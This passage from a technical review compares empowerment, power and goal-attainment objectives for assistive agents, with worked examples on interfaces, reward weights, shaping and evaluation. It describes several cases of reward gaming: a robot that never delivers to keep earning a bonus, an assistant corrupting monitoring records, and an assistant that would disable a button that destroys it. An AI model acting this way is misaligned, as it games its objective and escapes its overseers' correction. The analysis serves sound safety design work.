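Even with random rewards, going to the state with more power is not always best. In one example in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, an agent can move to a state that leads to three end states, or take a more direct route to two of them. The first move leads to more power (0.75 against 0.67), but the direct route is better with probability 2/3. The paper also describes the required symmetries as hard to satisfy, although it proves a result with looser conditions for agents that care only about their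 long-run average reward.

### A guarantee about average reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* links the reward that its assistant maximises to the reward that a person receives. Let 𝓔 be the person's effective empowerment, added up over time with discounting, and let J be the person's expected reward, averaged over the reward functions they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is

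√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J,

where e ≈ 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Effective empowerment therefore sets a lower bound on the square of the average reward. Rearranged, J is at least (e/β)√𝓔. If β is 10 and 𝓔 is 1 (in units of natural logarithms), the average reward is at least 0.27, and raising 𝓔 to 4 doubles this minimum to 0.54.

The proof makes four assumptions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational and responds to the assistant's actual policy.
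- Every way of distributing reward over the states is equally likely.
- The person can reach any state if they have unlimited time.
- The discount factor γ is close enough to 1, so the horizon is long.

The last two assumptions work against each other. If a person can always get from any room to any other, the door they choose now has almost no effect on where they will be in the distant future. The proof uses this fact. As γ approaches 1, the present action and the later state are related only because both depend on what the person wants. Effective empowerment can therefore shrink towards zero in the limit where the theorem applies, and the guaranteed reward shrinks with it. Assuming that every state stays reachable also excludes permanent losses, which an assistant should avoid most.

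The average over rewards also doesn't show how any one person fares. Suppose a person has one of four equally likely goals and could reach any of them with probability 0.5. An assistant then changes the environment so that three of the goals can be reached with probability 0.8 and the fourth can't be reached at all. The average chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but a person with the fourth goal now has no chance of reaching it. The average leaves out this loss, much as a reward for one user's empowerment leaves out harm to a bystander.

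*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. Its example is a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer holiday destinations to choose from. An assistant that maximised the family's options would have a reason to discourage them from having the child. Similarly, Franzmeyer and colleagues' acting agent kept another agent out of the dead end that held that other agent's apple.

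### Options a person can use

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent that acts optimally. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* points out that this gives strange results. For example, everybody counts as able to win the lottery, because some policy would buy the winning ticket. In its formal example, an agent has an astronomically large number of actions. In one state, half of them lead to one place and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to a third place, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An optimal agent has more power in the second state because it can reach three places from there instead of two. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth places, so in practice it has two options in the first state and one in the second. The appendix therefore suggests calculating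 power from the best policy the agent knows.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, apply the same idea to people. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. Goal attainment is the discounted probability of getting there if the person tried:

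C_g(s) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γ_h · E[C_g(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, γ_h is a discount factor slightly below 1, and C_g is 0 if the episode ends outside g. This resembles Krakovna and colleagues' reachability, but the average E uses a model of what the person would really do, mistakes included. The person's power is then

I_h(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ, with the sum over all the possible goals g.

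A person who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from several requirements, including that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing and that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. The second requirement means that ζ, the exponent on each goal's probability of success, must be greater than 1, and they suggest 2. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time give 0 bits.

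The measure differs from effective empowerment in how it treats habits. Someone who always presses the same button of the unreliable light switch has no effective empowerment, but their goal attainment is still 0.9 for "on" and 0.9 for "off", because the calculation is based on what would happen if they wanted the light off.

It also takes account of how well people cope with long menus. Heitzig and Potham consider a Boltzmann-rational person who chooses once from k options, each leading to a different goal, and show that their power is greatest when

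k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

The table uses β = 3 and ζ = 2, for which the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the intended one | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options to the menu. The best length depends heavily on the model. Here, every extra option is another chance to make a mistake, whereas real people can search an alphabetical list of a hundred items quite well. With ζ = 1.1 instead of 2, the best menu would have about 190 options.

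A person's mistakes also give the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of waiting reduces the value of success by 1%. Their formula gives a goal attainment of 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks once, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice. Rewarding the assistant for empowerment instead would give it no reason to ask. These are calculations for small invented situations, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests with real people to future work.

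### From goal attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate attainment to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. Suppose a person has one of N equally likely goals. An observer doesn't know the goal but sees the whole trajectory ξ, the sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation is the mutual information I(G; ξ) between the goal G and the trajectory. It is at most log₂ N bits, and it reaches that maximum when the observer can always identify the goal from the trajectory.

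Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ 𝔈.

Each part has a fairly simple reason behind it:

- B is a minimum that follows from goal attainment. If people usually get what they pursue, an observer can guess the goal from what they got. No trajectory may satisfy two goals at once, since the guess would then be ambiguous.
- I(A → ξ) is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory. At every step, it counts what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already revealed. It is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does.
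- 𝔈 is empowerment, here for whole trajectories and for a person who can react along the way. It is the largest value of the directed information over all ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of those ways.

If p is the average goal attainment and ζ is 1, the minimum is

B = log₂ N − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1),

where h(x) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities x and 1 − x, and B is zero when p is no better than guessing. With four goals, an attainment of 0.9 guarantees 1.37 bits of revelation, an attainment of 0.5 guarantees only 0.21 bits, and certain success guarantees the full 2 bits.

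For the light switch with the two goals "on" and "off", all four quantities equal 0.53 bits, so it makes no difference which one an assistant maximises. In general, though, high empowerment does not ensure any attainment, even though high attainment ensures some empowerment.

### Three interfaces for four goals

Suppose a person cannot leave their bed and controls their room through a panel. An assistant decides which of three panels they get. Each time they use it, they want one of four things: tea, music, a warmer room or an open window. They can press one button.

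The first panel has 1,024 buttons, each of which puts a different background pattern on the panel's screen and does nothing else. The second has four buttons, labelled tea, music, heat and window, but they are wired incorrectly. The tea button brings music, the music button brings heat, the heat button opens the window and the window button brings tea. The third has the same four buttons, and each does what it is labelled to do.

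| Panel | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals attained | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 background patterns | 10 bits | 0 | 0 of 4 | −∞ |
| Four buttons, all swapped | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 of 4 | −∞ |
| Four working buttons | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 of 4 | 2 bits |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the patterns because they give 8 bits more of it. The person's choice of pattern reveals nothing about their goal, since somebody who wants tea has no reason to pick one pattern over another. Even if the person used the patterns as a code for what they wanted, their choice could reveal at most 2 bits, as there are only four goals.

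Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the margin can be as large as one likes. Their example also has four goals and gives the person three steps. On a board of seven switches that do nothing useful, the person can flip one switch or wait at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. With the useful controls, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

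Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that effective empowerment has the same problem, but this is true only if people use the irrelevant settings. A person who ignores the patterns generates no information with them, so an assistant that maximised effective empowerment would choose the working buttons as long as the person's goals varied. If a bored person pressed pattern buttons at random, the patterns would again be worth 10 bits.

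The swapped panel is a problem for both kinds of empowerment and for goal revelation. An observer who knows about the swap can tell from the music that the person wanted tea, so the goal is as visible as it would be with working buttons. Any measure that stays the same when somebody relabels the goals can't distinguish the swapped panel from a working one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with an earlier version of this observation, that shuffling the keys of an assistive interface does not change how much information a user's commands carry about the next state.

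This problem is less serious if the person can learn. The example assumes that they keep pressing the tea button when they want tea. Most people would discover the swap within a day, press the window button instead, and then attain all four goals. Reddy and colleagues' solution relies on people's reactions. It assumes that users give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, and it adds a term that penalises the noise. But learning would not help with the patterns, because no button on that panel delivers tea. It also would not help if the swap changed every hour or if the first mistake was dangerous.

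### Agreement in random environments

These panels are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 generated environments that were not designed to make them differ. Each environment had 50 states. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and the probability that each action would lead to each outcome was set at random. Each outcome was one of the person's possible goals, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve the current goal.

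On average, a state's empowerment was 0.585 bits, its goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and the minimum guaranteed by attainment was 0.274 bits. The researchers used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to compare how the measures ranked the 50 states. τ was 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the attainment-based minimum, and 0.58 between empowerment and that minimum.

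Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the attainment-based minimum did so in 41.8%. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only about 2% of the time, so this agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. The disagreements were also mostly small, since the state with the highest attainment-based minimum scored at least as high on revelation as about 96% of the states.

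However, the set-up favours agreement between empowerment and revelation. Every outcome is something the person might want and the labels are never swapped, so neither problem with the panels can arise, and the simulated people never make mistakes. Agreement also fell as the environments grew, from a τ of 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments are far larger, and most of their distinguishable states don't matter to anybody.

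### What a list of goals costs

An obvious objection to attainment is that calculating it requires a list of possible goals and a model of how a person would pursue each one, which empowerment was meant to avoid. A designer who had reliable versions of both might as well infer the person's goal and help with that.

Heitzig and Potham answer that their measure requires only a list of goals people might have, not knowledge of what this person wants now. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of their work, already relates power to any condition a person might desire. They suggest that large language models could supply the goals, since these models have learned a lot about what people generally want. An inference assistant acts on whichever goal on its list looks most likely, and in AvE's grid it failed in nearly half of the harder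 trials when the list lacked the true goal. An attainment assistant tries to keep every goal on the list achievable, so it is less likely to sacrifice one for another.

But a goal missing from the list still adds nothing to measured power, and a list that is too long includes irrelevant options. Suppose a designer wants to be neutral and makes every distinguishable state a separate goal. Each of the 1,024 background patterns is then a goal the person can attain with certainty, so the useless panel has 10 bits of power as well as 10 bits of empowerment. The attainment formula excludes irrelevant options only if somebody has already decided that tea is a goal and a background pattern isn't.

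Empowerment also requires this decision, since leaving the screen out of the state description would reduce the empowerment of the patterns to zero. The formula treats every distinguishable result the designer includes as equally worth having, which amounts to a list of goals that nobody has checked. Writing the list out takes more work, but it lets other people see what is missing.

The need for a model of the person is a larger added drawback. If the model assumes that people learn any interface immediately, the swapped panel looks as good as the working one, and if it assumes that they never learn, the assistant may withhold controls they could have mastered. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system could come to rely on convenient but inaccurate models and goal sets, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that an assistant can game the choice of goals if it has any influence over it. Empowerment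 needs no such model because its maximum covers every way a person could act, but this also credits the person with skills they may not have.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a partial check that uses records of real behaviour. Let p be the share of sessions in which people get what they were pursuing, and let q be the share of all listed goals that an average session satisfies, whether anybody wanted them or not. Goal revelation is then at least

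p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

If people succeed in 90% of sessions and a session satisfies 1.2 of the four goals on average, q is 0.3 and the minimum is 1.15 bits. The swapped panel still scores 0.42 bits, because outcomes that never match a person's goal also give some information about that goal. p therefore needs to be monitored separately. The formula also requires a record of what each person was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using it only for monitoring, because an assistant rewarded for a high score might find ways to corrupt the records.

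Attainment has the same weakness as average reward when one goal conflicts with the rest. Heitzig and Potham calculate that an assistant maximising people's long-term power would usually let them pause it, but would disable a button that destroyed it. Destroying the assistant is one of the goals on the list, but without its help people would be less able to attain many of the others.

They suggest a compromise in which the assistant weights each goal by how likely it thinks the person is to have it, and updates the weights as it watches. For the person at the two locked doors, equal weights favour the door to the library and the gym by two to one. If the assistant is 70% sure that the person wants the studio, the weights favour the studio door by 0.7 to 0.3. The assistant would then depend partly on inferring the person's goal, and a wrong inference could do more harm the more confident the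 assistant was in it.

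## Combining the term with the agent's own task

Even if the measure counts exactly the right options, the designer must still choose the weight λ. Most acting agents have their own task, and λ sets how much of it they give up for another agent's options. If λ is too small, the term doesn't change the agent's behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may stop doing its task.

### How the studies set the weight

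| Study | Task reward | Weight on the auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (AvE, Lunar Lander) | Yes | Fixed at 0.001 |
| Du and colleagues (SCIC) | Yes | Fixed; 0.01 was the best of five values |
| van der Heiden and colleagues | Yes | Fixed at 1 |
| Jaques and colleagues, visible actions | Yes | Raised during training to 0.146 in Cleanup and 0.224 in Harvest |
| Jaques and colleagues, messages | None for the Cleanup message policy | Raised to 2.752 in Cleanup and 4.825 in Harvest |
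| Jaques and colleagues, learned model of others | Yes | Raised to 0.620 in Cleanup and 2.521 in Harvest |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | None, apart from a boundary penalty in the tag game | The auxiliary reward is the whole objective |

Franzmeyer and colleagues' results show how an agent behaves when helping is its only task, but not how much it would still help if helping made it do worse at a task of its own.

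For AvE, Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots, kept the value that performed best, and used it with real people. Although the empowerment term doesn't use the pilots' goal, the designer needs to know the goal to tune the weight this way, because measuring how well pilots do in Lunar Lander requires knowing where the flags are.

### Why a bit has no price in task reward

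λ is a price, in units of task reward per bit, and neither unit is fixed. Multiplying every task reward by 100 does not change which policy is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, note from utility theory. An agent that earns 1 point per apple and an agent that earns 100 should therefore behave alike. Once the reward includes an auxiliary term, they no longer do, unless the designer also multiplies λ by 100.

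The number of bits is just as arbitrary. A person who can go to any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If the designer's state description also records which of four chairs the person sits in, the same person has 4 bits, and the term doubles.

Setting λ to 1 still involves this choice. In van der Heiden and colleagues' navigation task, the team loses reward in proportion to its distance from the landmarks, so a weight of 1 equates one unit of empowerment with one unit of distance. The researchers computed empowerment with natural logarithms. Measuring it in bits would have made the term 44% larger.

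An apple is always worth 1 point in Jaques and colleagues' games, yet their best weights for the influence reward differ by a factor of 33. Part of the reason is probably that they measured influence in different ways, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the smallest weight and the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the largest.

Even a small weight on an empowerment bonus can make it outweigh the task reward, because the bonus arrives at every step while the task reward often arrives only once, at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, a bonus of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and with 0.99 it is worth 100.

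### A short path and a detour

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel. Delivery earns 1 point and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.95. On the short path, the robot arrives at step 3 but blocks a neighbour's doorway, so the neighbour has 0 bits instead of 2 at steps 0, 1 and 2. On the detour, it arrives at step 7 and blocks nobody. It can also wait somewhere harmless and never deliver.

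The designer could add a bonus of λ for each bit the neighbour has, at every step before the robot arrives, or subtract a penalty of λ for each bit the neighbour loses because of the robot.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Total bonus | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 0.95³ = 0.857 | 0 | 2λ(1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 5.71λ |
| Detour | 0.95⁷ = 0.698 | 2λ(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 12.07λ | 0 |
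| Never delivers | 0 | 2λ/(1 − 0.95) = 40λ | 0 |

With the bonus, the detour beats the short path when

0.698 + 12.07λ > 0.857, so λ > 0.159/12.07 ≈ 0.013.

Never delivering beats the detour when

40λ > 0.698 + 12.07λ, so λ > 0.698/27.93 ≈ 0.025.

The robot therefore takes the short path when λ is below 0.013, makes the detour when λ is between 0.013 and 0.025, and never delivers the parcel when λ is above 0.025. The upper limit does not depend on the route, because a robot at the destination can either collect 1 point now or keep collecting a bonus worth 40λ in total, and these are equal at λ = 1/40. The Lunar Lander copilot that hovered when its bonus was weighted too heavily had much the same incentive.

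With the penalty, the detour beats the short path when

0.698 > 0.857 − 5.71λ, so λ > 0.159/5.71 ≈ 0.028.

There is no upper limit this time. Never delivering earns 0, which is less than 0.698 at any weight.

The penalty version equals the bonus version minus a constant 2λ per step. In an episode of fixed length, that constant would lower every policy's total equally, so the best policy would stay the same. Here the robot decides how long the episode lasts, so the bonus rewards it for making the episode longer. Continuing the bonus after delivery, for as long as the neighbour keeps the options, also removes this incentive. The short path is then worth 0.857 + 34.29λ and the detour 0.698 + 40λ. The robot always delivers, and it takes the detour when λ is above 0.028, the same threshold as with the penalty.

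The range of useful bonus weights is narrow and shifts with details that have nothing to do with the neighbour. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 shifts it to between 0.0028 and 0.005, and counting the neighbour's options as 4 bits instead of 2 shifts it to between 0.0066 and 0.0125. With a bonus weight of 0.02, the robot takes the detour in the original example but never delivers in either variant. With a penalty weight of 0.05, it takes the detour in all three cases.

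A penalty can still be too heavy. At λ = 0.1 the short path is worth only 0.287, so the robot would accept a detour of up to 24 steps to spare its neighbour three steps of obstruction. If there were no harmless route, it would refuse to deliver once λ exceeded 0.857/5.71 ≈ 0.15. Whether refusing is a mistake depends on how important the parcel is and how much the obstruction would harm the neighbour.

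### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning. They usually want the final behaviour to stay the same, but the added rewards can change it. In one well-known case, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards its destination learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap.

Ng and colleagues give a form of extra reward that prevents this, known as potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential whenever it moves from s to s′:

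F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential is 0.1 times the neighbour's empowerment, so it is 0.2 while the doorway is clear and 0 while the robot blocks it. With γ = 0.95, moving into the doorway earns 0.95 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. Moving out at the next step earns 0.95 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.19, or 0.1805 after one step of discounting. The discounted total is −0.0195.

A robot that stays clear for both steps earns 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.01 at each step. Its discounted total is −0.01 − 0.0095 = −0.0195, the same as for the robot that blocks the door. The blocking robot recovers its entire penalty, so the two steps the neighbour spends behind the door don't affect the total.

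This happens on any path. When the discounted rewards are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends remain:

Σ γᵗ F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer sets the potential to zero where the episode ends, the term adds the same total, −Φ(s₀), to every path from the same start. So the delivery robot would keep taking the short path however large the potential was.

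Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward that preserves the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. A designer who wants the robot to make a detour for others that it would otherwise not make has to change the best policy, so the added term cannot be potential-based.

Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted an extra reward that would not harm performance once the agents had found a good policy. However, they add the empowerment of the next state to the task reward without subtracting that of the present state, so the guarantee for potential-based rewards does not cover their method. In one of their illustrated runs, an agent passed over the closest landmark and went to one further from its partner. The team did well with this term, but a potential-based version would have ensured that the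 term could not hurt performance.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ(s) to the agent's starting estimates of what its actions are worth. The agent therefore starts with an estimate of which states are good and corrects it through experience.

With several learners there may be no single best policy, so the usual target is a Nash equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that shaping one or more agents leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. This is because shaping does not change an agent's best response to the others' fixed policies, and in an equilibrium every agent's policy is a best response. They also extend Wiewiora's result to several learners.

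But shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes what they try early on. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow bridge. Each prefers to cross first but would rather wait than collide, so it is an equilibrium for either one to cross first while the other waits. A potential based on the second robot's options might lead the first robot to try waiting, and both might then settle into that pattern. Devlin and Kudenko cite earlier experiments in which shaping made agents more likely to reach an equilibrium with higher rewards. So shaping can help another agent when giving way is already part of an equilibrium, but it cannot get the delivery robot to take a longer route if the robot gets nothing in return.

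### Changing the weight during training

Jaques and colleagues raised the influence weight gradually, over 20 to 350 million steps. This gives agents time to learn the basics of the game first, although it sometimes delayed the improvement from the influence reward. The final weight matters just as much as it would without the gradual increase, because by the end the agents learn from the full combined reward. If a designer gradually raised the delivery robot's bonus from 0 to 0.03, the best policy would change from the short path to the detour, and then to never delivering.

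Fading the weight out has the opposite effect. Van der Heiden and colleagues give a reason to consider it for the social influence reward. The average of this reward cannot exceed the entropy of the acting agent's own actions, so an agent with two actions must take the less common one at least 11% of the time to average 0.5 bits of influence, even if that action is worse for the task. They suggest designers may need to restrain the term once the agents have a good strategy.

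Fading suits a term meant to help a team discover how to work together. Kim and colleagues' hunters no longer needed the shared random signal once they had learned to hunt. But fading is a poor fit for a term meant to protect someone whose interests are missing from the task reward. Suppose the delivery robot has learned the detour with a bonus weight of 0.02, and the designer then steadily reduces the weight to zero over a million training steps. The short path becomes the better choice when the weight falls below 0.013, about a third of the way through. The robot may keep taking the detour for a while, but further training favors the short path.

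### Setting a limit instead of a price

A designer can also avoid naming a price by limiting the harm. The agent then maximises its task reward subject to a condition:

expected loss of the other agent's options ≤ d.

The robot's neighbour loses 2(1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 5.71 discounted bits when the robot takes the short path and none when it takes the detour. With d = 0 the robot must always take the detour, and with d = 6 it can always take the short path.

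Training usually enforces such a limit by adjusting λ automatically. After each batch of episodes, the program compares the measured loss with the limit and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(loss − d)),

where η is a small step size. Too much obstruction raises the penalty, and too little lowers it. If somebody rescales the task so that a parcel pays 100 points instead of 1, the critical weight rises from 0.028 to 2.8, and the program finds it without help. A fixed penalty of 0.05 would stop working.

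The limit is still in bits, so it still depends on which outcomes count as different. It also applies to an average over episodes, so the robot can still cause harm in some of them. With d = 1, the robot can take the short path in 17.5% of episodes, since 0.175 × 5.71 ≈ 1. This raises its expected task reward from 0.698 to 0.726, the highest it can get within the limit. A neighbour could miss a train because the robot blocks the doorway that day, even if the doorway is clear on most days. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the limit to each episode or each step.

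If every route blocks the neighbour, a strict limit only permits the agent to wait, while a penalty would allow the delivery when it was important enough. The limit is therefore easier to defend for losses that no benefit should justify, such as trapping a person, and a penalty suits small inconveniences. A designer could use both. None of the studies in the table above sets a limit, so they provide no evidence on how well a limit works with these measures.

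### Checking whether the term worked

The combined reward is a poor guide to success because the agent can raise it in ways the designer did not intend. With a bonus weight of 0.03, the delivery robot that never delivers collects 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 points, while the one that makes the detour collects 0.698 + 0.362 = 1.06. An evaluator has to report the task reward separately to show that the higher-scoring robot delivers nothing. The neighbour's empowerment would not show this, since it stays at 2 bits with both robots.

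Franzmeyer and colleagues judge their acting agents by the affected agent's own reward, which shows whether the extra options were useful. Before training any agents on the choice measure, they also tested it by comparing the affected agent's immediate choice when its partner cooperated and when its partner acted at random. They report choice as a percentage of the maximum.

| Game | Situation | Immediate choice | Affected agent's reward |
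|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Random partner | 19.1% | 4.0% of the maximum |
| Foraging | Cooperative partner | 55.3% | 94.3% of the maximum |
| Tag | Low performance | 26.9% | −7.55 |
| Tag | High performance | 56.7% | −2.11 |

This test takes little effort, and a measure that failed it would not be worth training on. Passing it is weaker evidence, because the tested situations arose without anyone trying to raise the measure. An agent that does try to raise it may find other situations where choice is high but reward is low, as in the earlier example of the removed apple.

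A group's total reward can hide what happens to its members. Jaques and colleagues trained some agents to maximise a mix of their own reward and everybody else's, and these groups earned higher totals in both games. In Cleanup, however, every solution they found that scored more than 20 points left at least one agent with nothing or less. They therefore also multiplied each total by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality:

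G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is agent i's reward and N is the number of agents. If two agents earn 50 points each, G is 0 and the score stays at 100, but if one earns all 100 points, G is 0.5 and the score falls to 50. The influence agents still did better on this adjusted score.

Effects on bystanders need to be measured separately because nothing in the training reward depends on them. Yang and colleagues' assistants looked successful until someone measured the effect on the bystander. Some losses to bystanders are intended, though. In the tag game, the pursuers are bystanders by this definition, and the helpers' whole purpose is to reduce the pursuers' catches. The designer has to decide beforehand whose losses matter.

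To attribute any of these results to the auxiliary term, the evaluator has to train the same agent without it. The comparison agent should have the same inputs and the same network, since either can improve results without the term. In Jaques and colleagues' first experiment, letting agents see one another's actions was enough to raise the group's reward, so comparing the influence agents only with ordinary learners would have exaggerated the effect of the influence reward. The comparison agent should also get as much tuning as the agent with the term, which would otherwise have more chances to score well by luck.

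Finally, an acting agent may have learned to help only the partner it trained with. The simplest test is to freeze its policy and pair it with agents from other training runs, or with agents that have different habits and goals. Du and colleagues came close to this test in Lunar Lander by pairing every copilot with every simulated pilot. But they report each pilot's result with the best copilot, which does not show how a copilot performs on average with pilots it has not trained with. Their human participants were also new to the copilots, but the copilots kept learning during the games, so they could adapt to each person in a way a frozen copilot could not.
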